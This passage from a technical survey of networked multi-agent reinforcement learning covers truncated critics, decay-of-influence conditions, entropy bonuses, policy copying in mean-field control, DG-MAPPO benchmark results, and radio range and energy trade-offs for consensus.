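Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ ≤ ρ < 1 for every agent i

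and it gives decay at rate ρ with c = r̄/(1 − ρ). Suppose each neighbour's coefficient is 0.1 and the agent's own is 0.5. The sum is 0.7 on a path and 0.9 on a square grid, but 1.3 if each agent has eight neighbours. The condition therefore limits both the strength of the interactions and their number.

If the objective is also discounted, the rate is ργ. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5, the bound at κ = 3 is about 0.12 r̄, compared with 96 r̄ from discounting alone.

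The theorem gives no guarantee for agents with queues, because they don't meet its condition. A signal with twenty waiting cars can't clear them in ten seconds, so its next queue is certain to differ from that of a signal with none. Its own coefficient is then 1, and the sum can't be below one however weakly the signals affect each other. The same is true of the wireless network in Qu and colleagues' (2020) experiment if packets can wait for more than one step. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, though, and they found that decay held in most systems they generated at random.

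Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, loosen the condition by taking the policy into account. In their example, agent 2's next state copies agent 1's action. Considering every possible action gives the strongest possible coupling, 1. But if agent 1 chooses "on" with probability 0.5 in one state and 0.6 in another, its state shifts agent 2's next state by only 0.1. They therefore bound the influence of states on next states by the matrix

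H = Eˢ + EᵃΠ

Eˢ measures how strongly states affect next states when actions are fixed, Eᵃ how strongly actions affect next states, and Π how strongly states affect each agent's action probabilities. For a softmax policy with temperature τ, the entries of Π are at most L/(2τ), where L measures how much the softmax inputs change with the state. Raising τ makes policies more random and the system more local, but usually lowers reward. A queue that can't clear in one step still fails this test, because its entry in Eˢ is 1.

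Chakraborty and colleagues also replace the row sums with the *spectral radius* of H, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Suppose two agents each affect themselves with strength 0.6, and agent 1 affects agent 2 with strength 0.6. Agent 2's row sums to 1.2, so H fails the row-sum test, but its spectral radius is 0.6, so it passes the spectral-radius test.

However, row sums still matter for large teams, because passing the spectral test doesn't guarantee decay that is uniform in team size. If we extend the example to a long one-way road where every signal affects itself and the next signal with strength 0.6, the spectral radius is still 0.6. But the formula of Chakraborty and colleagues gives a bound of 2.5 × 1.5^k on a signal's effect k links downstream, which grows with distance. If the strength between neighbours is 0.3 instead, the rows sum to 0.9 and the bound is 2.5 × 0.75^k,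 which shrinks with distance.

### Truncated critics

If influence decays, agent i can replace Qᵢ with a *truncated critic* Q̂ᵢ, which takes in only the states and actions of its κ-hop neighbourhood. Any weighted average of Qᵢ over the distant agents' states and actions is within cρ^(κ+1) of the true value. The *scalable actor-critic* algorithm of Qu and colleagues (2019) learns such critics and uses them to improve the policies. It repeats three steps:

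1. The agents act for T steps with fixed policies. After each step, every agent updates one entry of its table Q̂ᵢ by temporal-difference learning, using its own reward and its neighbourhood's states and actions.
2. Each agent collects the critic values of all agents within κ links, adds them up, divides by N and multiplies by its own score, ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ|sᵢ).
3. It adds up these products over the T steps, with later ones discounted, and moves its policy in that direction.

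The sum in step 2 makes the agents cooperate. Signal B's update includes the critics of A and C, so sending too much traffic to C counts against B. The value of an agent more than κ links from B hardly depends on B's action. Because B's score function also averages to zero, leaving that agent out of the sum hardly changes the average gradient.

Leaving out distant agents' rewards removes noise from the gradient. In the sum-of-choices game, an agent that counts only the rewards of an m-agent neighbourhood still has an average gradient of 1, but the variance falls from N − 1 to m − 1. At κ = 2, the variance is 4 on a ring and 12 on a grid, whether there are a hundred agents or a million.

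Agents need messages from their κ-hop neighbourhoods during training but not during execution. At κ = 0 they exchange no messages, and the algorithm reduces to independent training.

The table sizes depend on the neighbourhood too. Suppose each agent has two states and two actions, which makes four combinations per agent.

| κ | Agents in view, ring | Table entries, ring | Agents in view, grid | Table entries, grid |
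|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 64 | 5 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 5 | 4⁵ = 1,024 | 13 | 4¹³ = 67 million |
| 3 | 7 | 16,384 | 25 | about 10¹⁵ |

A table for the whole team has 4^N entries, or about 10⁶⁰ for a hundred agents. At κ = 2, a truncated table has only 1,024 entries on the ring but still has 67 million on the grid. With ten-second steps, visiting each entry just once would take about three hours on the ring and at least 21 years on the grid. On a complete graph, κ = 1 already includes every agent, so truncation doesn't shrink the table.

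Qu and colleagues (2019) prove that after M policy updates, the average squared gradient is of order 1/√M, up to logarithms, plus a floor proportional to ρ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ)⁵. A larger κ lowers the floor but enlarges the neighbourhood's table, which increases the number of steps needed per update. The factor 1/(1 − γ)⁵ is 32 at γ = 0.5 and ten billion at γ = 0.99, so when γ is close to 1 the floor is far too high to be informative.

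### Letting credit fade gradually

An agent can also discount distant rewards instead of cutting them off at a fixed radius. Rashwan and colleagues split each reward equally among the agent that earned it and the agents with a link into that agent, and multiply it by γ. For a reward one step later, the split happens twice, and so on. On the one-way road from A to B to C, B and C each get half the credit for C's current reward. For C's reward one step later, A gets a quarter, B a half and C a quarter. Averaged over all agents, the resulting values equal the team's value.

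An alternative is to credit each agent with every reward it could have influenced by then. On most graphs, the number of these rewards grows quickly with time, which makes the estimates noisy. In firefighting, graph colouring and transmit power tasks, the fading critic outperformed both this alternative and a global critic, raising the average reward by up to 11%.

However, the equal split doesn't reflect which agents caused the outcome. If A alone causes a jam at C, A still gets only a quarter of the blame one step later. Rashwan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may do worse when distant agents have to coordinate. It also needs a known, fixed interaction graph.

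### A wider view needs more features

Since tables grow so quickly, a practical critic has to compress its neighbourhood into a limited number of features. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* analyses this case for linear critics with radius k. Its theorem bounds the average squared gradient, up to constants, by

sampling error + (function-approximation error)² + ρ^(2(k+1))

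The sampling error comes from finite data and from critics that lag behind the changing policies. With the best fixed step sizes for a run of T steps, it falls roughly as T^(−2/5), so reaching 0.01 takes about 100,000 steps if we ignore constants and logarithms. The function-approximation error measures how badly the features fit the truncated critic, and more data doesn't reduce it. The last term, the *localisation error*, comes from ignoring distant agents. At ρ = 0.5, it falls from 0.06 at k = 1 to 0.004 at k = 3.

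Increasing k reduces the localisation error, but the same number of features must then describe more agents, which can increase the function-approximation error. The theorem also guarantees only an approximate stationary point, and the paper gives examples where such a point is a poor policy.

The accompanying experiment uses a network of machines that need maintenance. At each step, each machine is either healthy or unhealthy and chooses whether to intervene. Its reward is 1 if it is healthy and 0 otherwise, minus 0.2 if it intervenes. Its own intervention raises its chance of being healthy at the next step by only 0.01, while its neighbours' previous interventions raise it by up to 0.75. Intervening therefore mainly helps the neighbours, two steps later. In the long run, each machine's reward averages about 0.05 per step if none ever intervenes and about 0.68 if all always do.

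The tests used paths of 8 to 64 machines and grids of 9 to 64, with 3,000 training steps. The table shows the average reward per machine over four team sizes and three runs per size.

| Graph and critic | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path, 16 features | 0.057 | 0.676 | 0.566 | 0.392 |
| Path, separate tables | 0.057 | 0.369 | 0.173 | 0.057 |
| Grid, 8 features | 0.058 | 0.625 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
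| Grid, 64 features | 0.058 | 0.676 | 0.676 | 0.676 |
| Grid, separate tables | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

At k = 0, each machine considers only its own reward and learns not to intervene. A radius of k = 1 includes the neighbours who benefit, which is nearly all that matters here. A larger radius can add little, but the extra information still has to fit into the same number of features. On paths with 16 features, the reward fell from 0.676 at k = 1 to 0.392 at k = 3. With 32 features, every positive radius reached about 0.676 on paths, while grids needed 64 features. Team size made almost no difference when there were enough features. On grids with k = 1 and 64 features, nine machines averaged 0.680 and 64 machines averaged 0.675. With fewer features, team size could matter a lot. On grids with k = 3 and 32 features, nine machines still averaged 0.680, but teams of 16, 36 and 64 all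 stayed near 0.058, probably because their three-hop neighbourhoods contain more machines. At k = 2, the same 32 features gave erratic results, from 0.059 with 36 machines to 0.675 with 16.

The researchers chose this environment from five candidates because it illustrated the trade-off clearly, so the experiment doesn't show how common the trade-off is. The comparison with tables is also uneven. All machines shared one linear critic, but each had its own table, so the linear critic learned from up to 64 times as much data as each table. The tables' poor results therefore can't be due to their size alone.

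The theorem doesn't strictly cover this experiment. The paper places the environment at the boundary of the weak-interaction condition, but the coefficients sum to 1.8. A machine's neighbours contribute 0.8, and its record of its last action contributes 1 because its current action fully determines the next record. The policy-dependent matrix H of Chakraborty and colleagues is more informative. Its rows sum to 0.83 plus the policy's reactivity, so influence provably decays for any policy whose action probabilities vary by less than 0.17 with the machine's own state, such as always intervening.

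### Leaving out irrelevant variables

Even nearby agents have some variables that don't matter. For example, a car waiting to turn west won't join the queue at the next junction east. In *Causality Meets Locality*, Liang, Shi and colleagues (2025) have each agent learn which variables affect which, then work backwards from its own reward. The agent keeps the parts of its own state that directly affect the reward, then the variables that affect those parts one step earlier, and so on for κ steps. It drops everything else from the critic's input.

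Suppose each of the 13 signals in a grid neighbourhood has three yes-or-no variables, one per turn. If a signal's critic needs all three of its own variables but only one from each of the other twelve signals, it needs 15 variables instead of 39. The number of state combinations falls from about 550 billion to 32,768. The critic also takes every neighbour's action as input, so the full table has more entries than that.

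The error is at most 2r̄γ^(κ+1)/(1 − γ), twice the bound for ordinary truncation. Dropping variables makes a given neighbourhood easier to learn, but the guarantee is still not useful when γ is close to one.

Liang and colleagues also use the learned structure to move policies between environments. They assume that the same variables affect each other in every environment and that a few numbers describe how environments differ. The agents train a policy that takes these numbers as input, then estimate the numbers for a new environment from a few trajectories. On two benchmarks, this method adapted faster than learning from scratch.

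### When the neighbourhood is wrong

Truncation fails when distant agents affect each other directly. If a thousand machines draw on one limited power supply, each machine's choice can affect all the others at the next step. Every agent is then a neighbour of every other, and the table at κ = 1 covers the whole team. If a designer uses a small neighbourhood anyway, the mistake may not show up in the agents' own data. In the maintenance experiment, a machine with k = 0 could predict its own rewards well and still learn the wrong policy, because the benefits of intervening went to machines it didn't count.

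Policies can also create links that the original interaction graph lacks. Suppose A's queue doesn't directly affect C's next queue, but B changes its lights in response to A's queue and releases cars to C. A's queue then affects C's within a single step. A neighbourhood that is wide enough when signals respond only to their own queues may therefore be too small when they also respond to other queues.

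The communication graph causes a separate problem because truncated critics need data from neighbours in the interaction graph, even if no communication link connects them. If B's cars go to C but B can't receive C's critic values, B's update leaves out C's queue, and B may learn to send C too many cars. Messages from signals that B doesn't affect won't help. Other agents can relay the missing values if a route exists, but that adds delay and network traffic. Qu and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that even direct links between interacting agents aren't enough for κ above one, and suggest consensus as a possible way to reduce the communication.

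Communication and interaction graphs also work best with opposite shapes. Consensus is slow on a path or ring, but truncation works well there because neighbourhoods stay small. An expander spreads messages quickly, but as an interaction graph it puts most of the team within a few links of each agent. The easiest case is a team whose members each affect only a few others but can send messages far beyond them.

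On one-way roads, messages have to travel in both directions. B's critic needs data on the queue upstream at A, because those cars will arrive at B, and B's policy update needs critic values from C, downstream, because B's cars go there. Qu and colleagues write that their method extends to directed graphs if "neighbours" means the agents with links into a given agent. This definition works for the critic, but in the policy update it would make B count A's queue, which B can't affect, and ignore C's.

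## Does training with limited communication end in a worse policy?

A small spectral gap slows training, but more training does not help a team that has settled on a poor policy. Missing messages can lead a team to settle on one, for example when a traffic signal's critic leaves out the queue that the signal's cars will join. This can also happen for reasons unrelated to training messages. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* gives two examples in which policy gradients fail even though every value the agents use is exact.

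### Two agents that settle for half

The first example is the earlier game in which two agents earn 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. If agent 1 chooses a with probability p and agent 2 with probability q, the expected reward is

J(p, q) = 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − p − q + 3pq

The derivative is 3q − 1 with respect to p and 3p − 1 with respect to q, so choosing action a more often helps agent 1 only if agent 2 chooses it more than a third of the time. If both start at 0.2, both derivatives are −0.4, and both agents lower their probabilities until they always choose b and earn 1. If agent 1 alone then raises p, the reward falls to 1 − p, and the agents can earn 2 only by switching to a together.

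If both agents follow these derivatives at the same speed, they end at b whenever p + q starts below 2/3. That happens for 2/9 of all starting points. Agents that both start at 1/2 reach the better outcome.

The margin shrinks in larger teams. Suppose N agents earn 2 if all choose a and 1 if all choose b, and all start with the same probability of choosing a. They reach the better outcome only if that probability is above 0.33 for two agents, 0.41 for three and 0.48 for ten. With ten agents at 1/2, the gradient still favours a, but its size is only 1/512, so sampling noise can easily push the team towards b.

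Agents that act separately can follow the best joint policy, in which everyone always chooses a, but they have more trouble learning it. A central controller that picks the pair (a, a) with probability x and (b, b) with probability y earns 2x + y, so it gains steadily by moving probability from (b, b) to (a, a). Separate agents making the same shift have to pass through mismatched pairs, which earn nothing.

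As in the Climb Game, a centralised critic doesn't remove this obstacle, because the agents still act separately. MAPPO and a networked actor-critic with a perfect critic can both fail because of it, so such a failure isn't evidence that limited communication leads to a worse policy.

The paper also builds a version in which each agent's reward depends only on its own state and action. Each agent can stay in a safe state with a reward of 1 per step, or leave for a meeting point with no reward. If both agents are at the meeting point, each usually moves on to a state with a reward of 10 before returning. The team receives about 6.2 per step if both always leave, and about 1.9 if both always stay. When both rarely leave, an agent that does so usually waits alone. The reward lost by leaving is proportional to the probability of leaving, whereas the chance of meeting is proportional to the square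 of that probability, so gradient updates make both agents more likely to stay.

### A gradient that vanishes at the worst policy

In the second example, agent 1 chooses left or right without seeing the state it controls. The team earns 1 in states L and R and nothing in M. Agent 2 has no choices.

| Current state | Next state after left | Next state after right |
|---|---|---|
| L | L | M |
| M | L | R |
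| R | M | R |

If agent 1 chooses left with probability p, the long-run average reward is

J(p) = 1 − p(1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − p))

At p = 1/2 the reward is 2/3 and the gradient is zero. Going left is better than average by 1/3 in state L, worse by 1/3 in state R, and makes no difference in M. The agent visits all three states equally often and can't tell them apart, so the effects cancel. Yet agent 1 would raise the reward to 10/13, or about 0.77, by changing only its own policy to p = 1/4.

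The paper defines an agent's *Nash gap* as the most it can gain by changing only its own policy. In the first example, the bad outcome has a Nash gap of zero because neither agent can improve on it alone. In this example, the gap is positive even though the gradient is zero. Most convergence theorems for networked methods guarantee only a small gradient, so they don't rule out even an easy improvement by a single agent.

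However, a real learner would be unlikely to stay at this point. The policy p = 1/2 is the worst one, and the reward approaches 1 as the agent gets closer to always going left or always right. Any sampling error moves p away from 1/2, and the gradient then moves it further away.

Giving the critic the hidden state would not change the gradient, because the actor would still have to use the same probability in all three states. The gradient would change if agent 1 received the state in a message during execution, because it could then learn to go left in L and right in R. Both examples therefore result from limits on how the agents act, and CTDE has the same limits unless its agents communicate during execution.

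### How strong an entropy bonus has to be

The paper's remedy is to reward randomness. The entropy of a policy in a given state is h = −Σ π(a) log π(a), which is zero if the agent always takes the same action and largest if it chooses uniformly. The agents maximise

J + ι Σᵢ Σₛ ωᵢ(s) h(πᵢ(·|s))

where ι sets the strength of the bonus and the fixed weights ωᵢ(s) add up to one over agent i's states. Each agent can compute the gradient of its own bonus without any messages.

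In the two-agent game with p = q, the reward has a peak at each end, p = 0 and p = 1. The bonus is largest in the middle. When ι is above about 0.32, the lower peak disappears, and above 0.75 the whole surface curves downwards and has a single peak.

| Strength ι | p at the peak | Original reward there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 |
| 0.33 | 0.998 | 1.99 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.66 |
| 160 | 0.501 | 0.75 |

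A mild bonus solves this game at almost no cost. The general theorem asks for much more. It guarantees convergence to the best value of the regularised objective, up to errors from the critic's features and from ignoring distant agents, if ι exceeds L/ω_min. Here ω_min is the smallest weight, and L limits how sharply the reward can curve upwards. The paper's explicit bound on L is

2N r̄ (Σᵢ|Aᵢ|) M(1 + 2M)

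where r̄ is the largest reward per agent, |Aᵢ| is the number of agent i's actions, and M is larger the longer the system takes to forget its starting state. For the two-agent game, with M = 2, the bound is 160. At that strength the agents choose almost at random and earn 0.75, which is less than they would earn in the trap. With ten agents, two actions each and the same r̄ and M, it is 4,000. The bound grows with the square of the team size, while the largest possible total reward grows only in proportion to it.

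The paper also bounds the loss in original reward caused by the bonus at ι times the sum of log|Aᵢ|. At ι = 160 this bound is about 222, in a game where no policy gets a reward above 2. The theorem also requires every action to keep some minimum probability, and it compares the result only with other policies that act separately on local states.

The entropy bonus can even reduce the team's reward. In the hidden-state example, the reward is the same for p and 1 − p, and entropy is highest at p = 1/2. Once the bonus is strong enough to leave a single peak, that peak must be at 1/2, so the theorem guarantees convergence to the policy with the lowest original reward.

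In the two-agent game, lowering the bonus gradually would avoid the loss of reward. If ι falls slowly from 0.75 to zero, the peak moves from p = 0.91 to p = 1, and the agents end up earning 2. The theorem covers only a fixed ι.

### Copying the policies that work

Most networked methods in the earlier sections exchange critics, rewards or targets. Agents can also exchange whole policies, which lets them change their policies more in one update than a gradient step allows. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* tests this on 500 interchangeable agents. In *mean-field control*, each agent's reward depends on its own state and action and on how the population is spread over the states, and the aim is to maximise the average return.

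Each agent has its own Q-network, and the population learns from one continuous run without resets. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents act for 20 steps. At each step they estimate the population's average reward from their own reward and those their neighbours send.
2. Each agent trains its Q-network on its own 20 steps, using the estimated average as the reward.
3. The agents try out their new policies for another 20 steps, and each adds up its own discounted rewards.
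4. Each agent broadcasts this score and its network's parameters, then adopts one of the policies it holds or receives, with a probability proportional to exp(score/τ).

At τ = 0.001, an agent choosing between policies with scores of 5 and 4 almost always takes the better one. At τ = 1, it does so 73% of the time. Benjamin and Abate raise τ from 0.001 to 1 during training because scores based on 20 steps are unreliable. Always copying the policy with the highest score generally led to lower and more variable returns.

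The agents move on a 20×20 grid and play six games. In two of them, the agents should do the same thing, and in the other four they should spread out.

| Game | What earns reward | Agents should |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | Standing where many others are | Gather |
| Target selection | Meeting many others at one of four targets | Gather |
| Disperse | Standing still in a sparsely populated place | Spread out |
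| Target coverage | Standing still at one of four targets, with few others there | Spread out |
| Beach bar | Standing still near the centre, but away from crowds | Spread out |
| Shape formation | Standing still on a ring, with few others nearby | Spread out |

Each agent's broadcasts reached all agents within a radius of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 times the grid's diagonal. Over five runs per setting, with one round of messages per iteration, networked agents outperformed independent ones in all six games at every radius. Independent agents hardly improved. Networked agents also outperformed the "centralised" learner at every radius in the four spreading games, but did worse than it in the two gathering games at radii of 0.2 to 0.6.

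Comparing communication radii is the most direct test of whether limited communication harms the final policy, because the rest of the algorithm stays the same. In the gathering games, larger radii did better. With ten rounds of messages instead of one, small radii did almost as well, though results varied more between runs, and fifty rounds added little. In the spreading games, small radii generally did better, most clearly in target coverage. If one round of messages reaches everyone, much of the population copies the same few policies and crowds into the same places. A smaller radius lets good policies spread while agents in different parts of the grid still have different ones. With ten rounds, small radii lost some of this advantage in target coverage.

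Even the smallest radius, though, covers roughly 90 to 100 of the grid's 400 squares for an agent in the middle, so the agent hears from more than a hundred others if the population is evenly spread. In a separate test, each link failed with a probability of 90%, which would leave such an agent about a dozen neighbours. The networked agents' results changed little. In shape formation, agents with some radii did better, probably because fewer of them copied the same policy, but those with the smallest radius did worse. The "centralised" population learned more slowly than before, even in the cluster game, because its links failed too.

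### What the "centralised" learner did

The "centralised" learner in these experiments trains on the data of one arbitrary agent and copies the result to every agent, whether or not it is any good. It uses only 20 of the 10,000 steps that the 500 agents together record for training in each iteration, so it isn't centralised training in the sense used here.

The networked agents, by contrast, produce 500 different updates, test them and keep the better ones. If the quality of an update followed a normal distribution and the tests were exact, the best of 500 would be about three standard deviations above the average. The paper formalises this advantage in its proof that networked agents improve faster than the "centralised" ones.

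Selection does not require a decentralised system. A server could collect the 500 scores and send out the best policies, and at a radius of 1.0 the agents have the same information as that server. The ablation tests also suggest that the gain comes from selection, because giving every agent the true average reward, or the true distribution of the population, helped neither the networked nor the independent agents.

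The experiments show that choosing among many noisy updates beats imposing one at random, and that agents can choose well with messages from only part of the population. They don't show that networked training beats CTDE, because they include neither a centralised critic nor a shared network trained on all agents' data. The settings may also favour selection, because Benjamin and Abate generally chose the lowest number of training steps they had tried, and updates based on little data vary more in quality.

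Another limit of choosing policies by each agent's own score is that the proof assumes an agent's return depends only on the quality of its policy and on how many others use the same one. This assumption fails if a traffic signal shortens its own queue by sending too many cars to the next junction. The signal would score well, and its neighbours would copy it. Crowding can also make scores misleading. In target coverage, a policy that always heads for the north-east corner scores well while few agents use it, but badly once everyone does.

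### Sharing experience, parameters or policies

Malucelli, Domini and colleagues (2025), in *Neighbor-Based Decentralized Training Strategies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do compare neighbour-based methods with centralised training. Each agent runs deep Q-learning and exchanges one of three things with its k nearest neighbours, measured by the shortest weighted path on the communication graph:

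- In *experience sharing*, an agent copies a fixed number of recorded steps from each neighbour's replay buffer into its own.
- In *neighbour averaging*, it mixes its neighbours' network parameters into its own.
- In *neighbour consensus*, it periodically replaces its network with that of the neighbour with the highest recent average reward.

Despite its name, neighbour consensus selects policies rather than averaging them, like the policy exchange in mean-field control. Malucelli and colleagues intend it for agents with the same observations and actions. Their rule leaves the agent's own score out of the comparison, so the best agent in a neighbourhood replaces its policy with a worse one. If two agents are each other's only neighbours, they swap networks at every exchange, and the better policy never spreads. The mean-field method avoids this by including the agent's own score.

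Another problem is that the formula for neighbour averaging adds a fraction α of the neighbours' average to the agent's own parameters without scaling those parameters down. If all agents already have the same parameters and α is 0.1, each exchange makes every parameter 10% larger, and ten exchanges multiply them by 2.6. An ordinary consensus step avoids this by giving the agent's own parameters a weight of 1 − α.

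Experience sharing has neither problem. The agents' networks stay different, and each agent has more data to learn from. The shared data can still mislead an agent whose role differs from its neighbour's, and it goes out of date as the policies change.

Malucelli and colleagues report that neighbour-based methods can perform about as well as centralised training in a cooperative task, while scaling better and communicating more efficiently. This evidence is more direct than that from the mean-field experiments because the comparison includes a central learner for the whole team. However, it applies to deep Q-learning and does not show how the same exchanges between neighbours would compare with MAPPO or QMIX.

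### Attention over several hops

The strongest published results against CTDE come from DG-MAPPO, a networked version of MAPPO by Shaik, Wang and Smereka (2026), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications*. Every agent has its own actor and critic, and neither takes in the global state. Instead, the agents pass messages before every action to build up a picture of it:

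1. Each agent starts with a list of numbers that describes its own observation, and sends it to its neighbours.
2. A small *attention network* gives the agent's own list and each one it receives a score for relevance. A softmax turns the scores into weights. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
3. The agent takes the weighted sum of the lists, passes it through a non-linear function and sends out the result.
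4. After K rounds, the result can contain information from agents up to K links away. The agent joins it to its own observation and feeds both to its actor and its critic.

In the standard version, K equals the number of agents, so information can cross any connected graph. Each agent trains its own actor and critic on its own data. Neighbouring agents average only their attention networks, and an extra penalty keeps their final lists similar.

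The main test was a set of ten StarCraft II maps with 3 to 25 agents, which can exchange messages when they are within nine distance units of each other. DG-MAPPO won every evaluation game on the three easy maps. The table gives win rates on the other seven maps in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets. HAPPO updates agents one after another, and MAT-Dec is a CTDE method based on a transformer network.

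| Map | Agents | DG-MAPPO | MAPPO | HAPPO | MAT-Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m vs 6m | 5 | 88.7 (4.7) | 88.2 (6.2) | 77.5 (7.2) | 83.1 (4.6) |
| 6h vs 8z | 6 | 95.0 (2.7) | 88.4 (5.7) | 76.2 (3.1) | 93.8 (4.7) |
| 8m vs 9m | 8 | 95.0 (4.1) | 93.8 (3.5) | 86.2 (4.4) | 95.0 (4.6) |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 8 | 91.9 (10.7) | 84.3 (19.4) | 82.8 (21.2) | 85.3 (7.5) |
| 10m vs 11m | 10 | 100.0 (1.4) | 96.3 (5.8) | 87.5 (6.7) | 100.0 (2.0) |
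| MMM2 | 10 | 98.9 (1.2) | 81.8 (10.1) | 88.8 (2.0) | 91.2 (5.3) |
| 25m | 25 | 95.3 (3.1) | 100.0 (2.7) | 95.0 (2.0) | 86.9 (5.6) |

DG-MAPPO came first or tied for first on every map except 25m. Most of its leads over the next-best method are small compared with the standard deviations. The clearest lead is 7.7 points, on MMM2. On 25m, which has by far the largest team, it scored 4.7 points below MAPPO. Shaik and colleagues took the other methods' scores from earlier publications, so differences in training may explain part of any gap.

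Shaik and colleagues then cut the range from nine units to four on two of the hardest maps. With as many rounds of messages as agents, the win rate fell from 95.0% to 83.8% on 6h vs 8z and from 98.9% to 93.1% on MMM2. With a single round at the shorter range, the win rates were 77.1% and 90.6%, respectively. More rounds helped on 6h vs 8z, but the difference on MMM2 was within the standard deviations. Shaik and colleagues describe the change both as a shorter communication range and as a shorter sight range. If the agents also saw less, missing messages may account for only part of the fall. The competing methods were not tested at the shorter range.

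In a simulated running robot, six agents each controlled one joint and communicated over a fixed, sparser graph that linked only adjacent joints. One round of messages gave returns comparable to those of the CTDE methods, three rounds made learning faster, and six rounds gave higher returns than the CTDE methods did.

Shaik and colleagues suggest that DG-MAPPO may be the first method to use no privileged central information. However, its agents all receive the same team reward, which a real system would have to compute from local rewards with further messages, for example by consensus. The agents also exchange attention parameters during training, and processed observations before every action.

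They therefore communicate during execution too, whereas the actors in the competing CTDE methods use only their own observations. That difference alone can make a better policy possible, as the hidden-state example shows. The results show that agents can learn strong policies without a central critic if they keep communicating during execution, but they do not establish that networked training matches centralised training when both teams have the same information to act on. Testing that would require a MAPPO team whose actors exchange the same messages, which Shaik and colleagues did not include.

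## What do radio range, bandwidth and energy allow?

When a team trains in a simulator, its training messages never leave the computer, so radio limits matter only for the messages that the trained agents send while acting. If the agents learn in the field, every training message also takes up time on a shared radio channel and uses battery energy.

Agents have to learn in the field when no simulator is accurate enough or when conditions change after deployment. Shaik and colleagues name off-road robots, sensor networks and search-and-rescue teams as cases where rough terrain and unreliable links allow only short-range communication. Even when agents learn in the field, messages sent while acting may make up most of the traffic in the long run. A robot that sends ten of these messages a second sends 864,000 a day for as long as it operates.

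### How far a radio has to reach

Suppose n agents stand at random points in a square with sides of length 1, and two agents can communicate if they are within a distance r of each other. If r is too small, some agent will probably have nobody in range. Gupta and Kumar (1999), in *Critical Power for Asymptotic Connectivity in Wireless Networks*, found the threshold for a disk of area 1, and it also holds for a large team in a square. Write the range as

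πr² = (ln n + c)/n

As n grows, the probability that the network is connected approaches one if and only if c grows without limit. The average number of neighbours is nπr², so agents need slightly more than ln n neighbours on average. If we ignore the edges of the square, a large team is connected with probability of about exp(−e^(−c)), which is 95% at c = 3.

Range also determines how fast the agents agree. In *Randomized Gossip Algorithms*, Boyd, Ghosh and colleagues (2006) studied pairwise gossip, where randomly chosen pairs of neighbours average their values. They proved that the averaging time on these random networks scales as 1/r², up to a logarithmic factor, so the spectral gap grows as r². Information spreads by a random walk with steps of length about r, which needs about 1/r² steps to cross the square. Choosing the contact probabilities optimally instead of uniformly doesn't improve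 this scaling.

To estimate the constant roughly, suppose every agent gives equal weight to all copies within range. The slowest-decaying pattern is half a wave across the square. Each round multiplies its amplitude by about 1 − π²r²/8, so the gap is about 1.2r². The table applies this estimate to a square kilometre with c = 3.

| Agents | Range | Average neighbours | Spectral gap | Rounds for a hundredfold cut |
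|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 309 m | 6 | 0.12 | 37 |
| 100 | 156 m | 8 | 0.030 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 56 m | 10 | 0.0039 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 20 m | 12 | 0.0005 | 9,600 |

These figures are optimistic, because agents near the edge have fewer neighbours and a random network that is only just connected has bottlenecks. The figures still show that if a team uses the shortest range that connects all its agents, the number of rounds grows almost in proportion to the number of agents.

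### The cheapest range

A longer range reduces the number of rounds but makes each transmission more expensive. Let one transmission cost e₀ + r^α, where e₀ is the energy for the electronics and r^α is the radiated energy, in units where radiating over the full width of the square costs 1. The *path-loss exponent* α measures how fast a signal weakens with distance, and typically lies between 2 and 6. With one broadcast per agent per round and a number of rounds proportional to 1/r², each agent's total energy is proportional to

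E(r) = (e₀ + r^α)/r² = e₀/r² + r^(α−2)

The first term falls with range. For α above 2 the second term rises, and setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest range:

r^α = 2e₀/(α − 2)

At α = 4 this is r⁴ = e₀, so the agents should radiate as much energy as their electronics use. At α = 2 the second term is constant, so the longest possible range uses the least energy.

Suppose α is 4 and the electronics use as much energy as radiating over 200 metres. The most energy-efficient range is then 200 metres. A hundred agents in a square kilometre can use this range because they need only 156 metres to be connected. Twenty agents in the same area need 309 metres, so each uses about 40% more energy than the formula's minimum.

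Barbarossa, Scutari and Swami (2007), in *Achieving Consensus in Self-Organizing Wireless Sensor Networks*, made a similar calculation of energy use, multiplying transmit power by convergence time. On a ring, energy use was lowest with every agent linked to every other when path loss was low, and with the fewest possible links when it was high. For 100 agents on a plane, it was lowest at an intermediate transmit power, and practically the same for random placement as for a regular grid. Their model favours long ranges more than the estimate above because each agent adds up its neighbours' influences instead of averaging them, so its state changes faster when it has more neighbours.

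The estimate leaves out interference. Nearby agents can't all transmit at once, so each round needs several time slots. Vanka, Haenggi and Gupta show in *Convergence Speed of the Consensus Algorithm with Interference and Sparse Long-Range Connectivity* that the number of slots grows as r^d in d dimensions, where r is the radio range. The spectral gap grows as r² in any dimension, so the speed of agreement scales as r^(2−d). Doubling the range therefore halves the time to reach agreement for agents along a road, makes no difference for agents spread over flat ground, and doubles the time for drones spread through a volume of air.

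Receiving also uses energy. On a plane, the number of agents that receive each broadcast grows as r² while the number of rounds falls as 1/r², so the total number of receptions doesn't depend on range. If every neighbour decodes every message, reception adds the same amount of energy at any range. The range that uses the least energy stays the same, but choosing it saves a smaller share of the total. The estimate also leaves out lost messages, fading signals and the option of giving each agent a different transmit power.

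### Sending a critic around a ring

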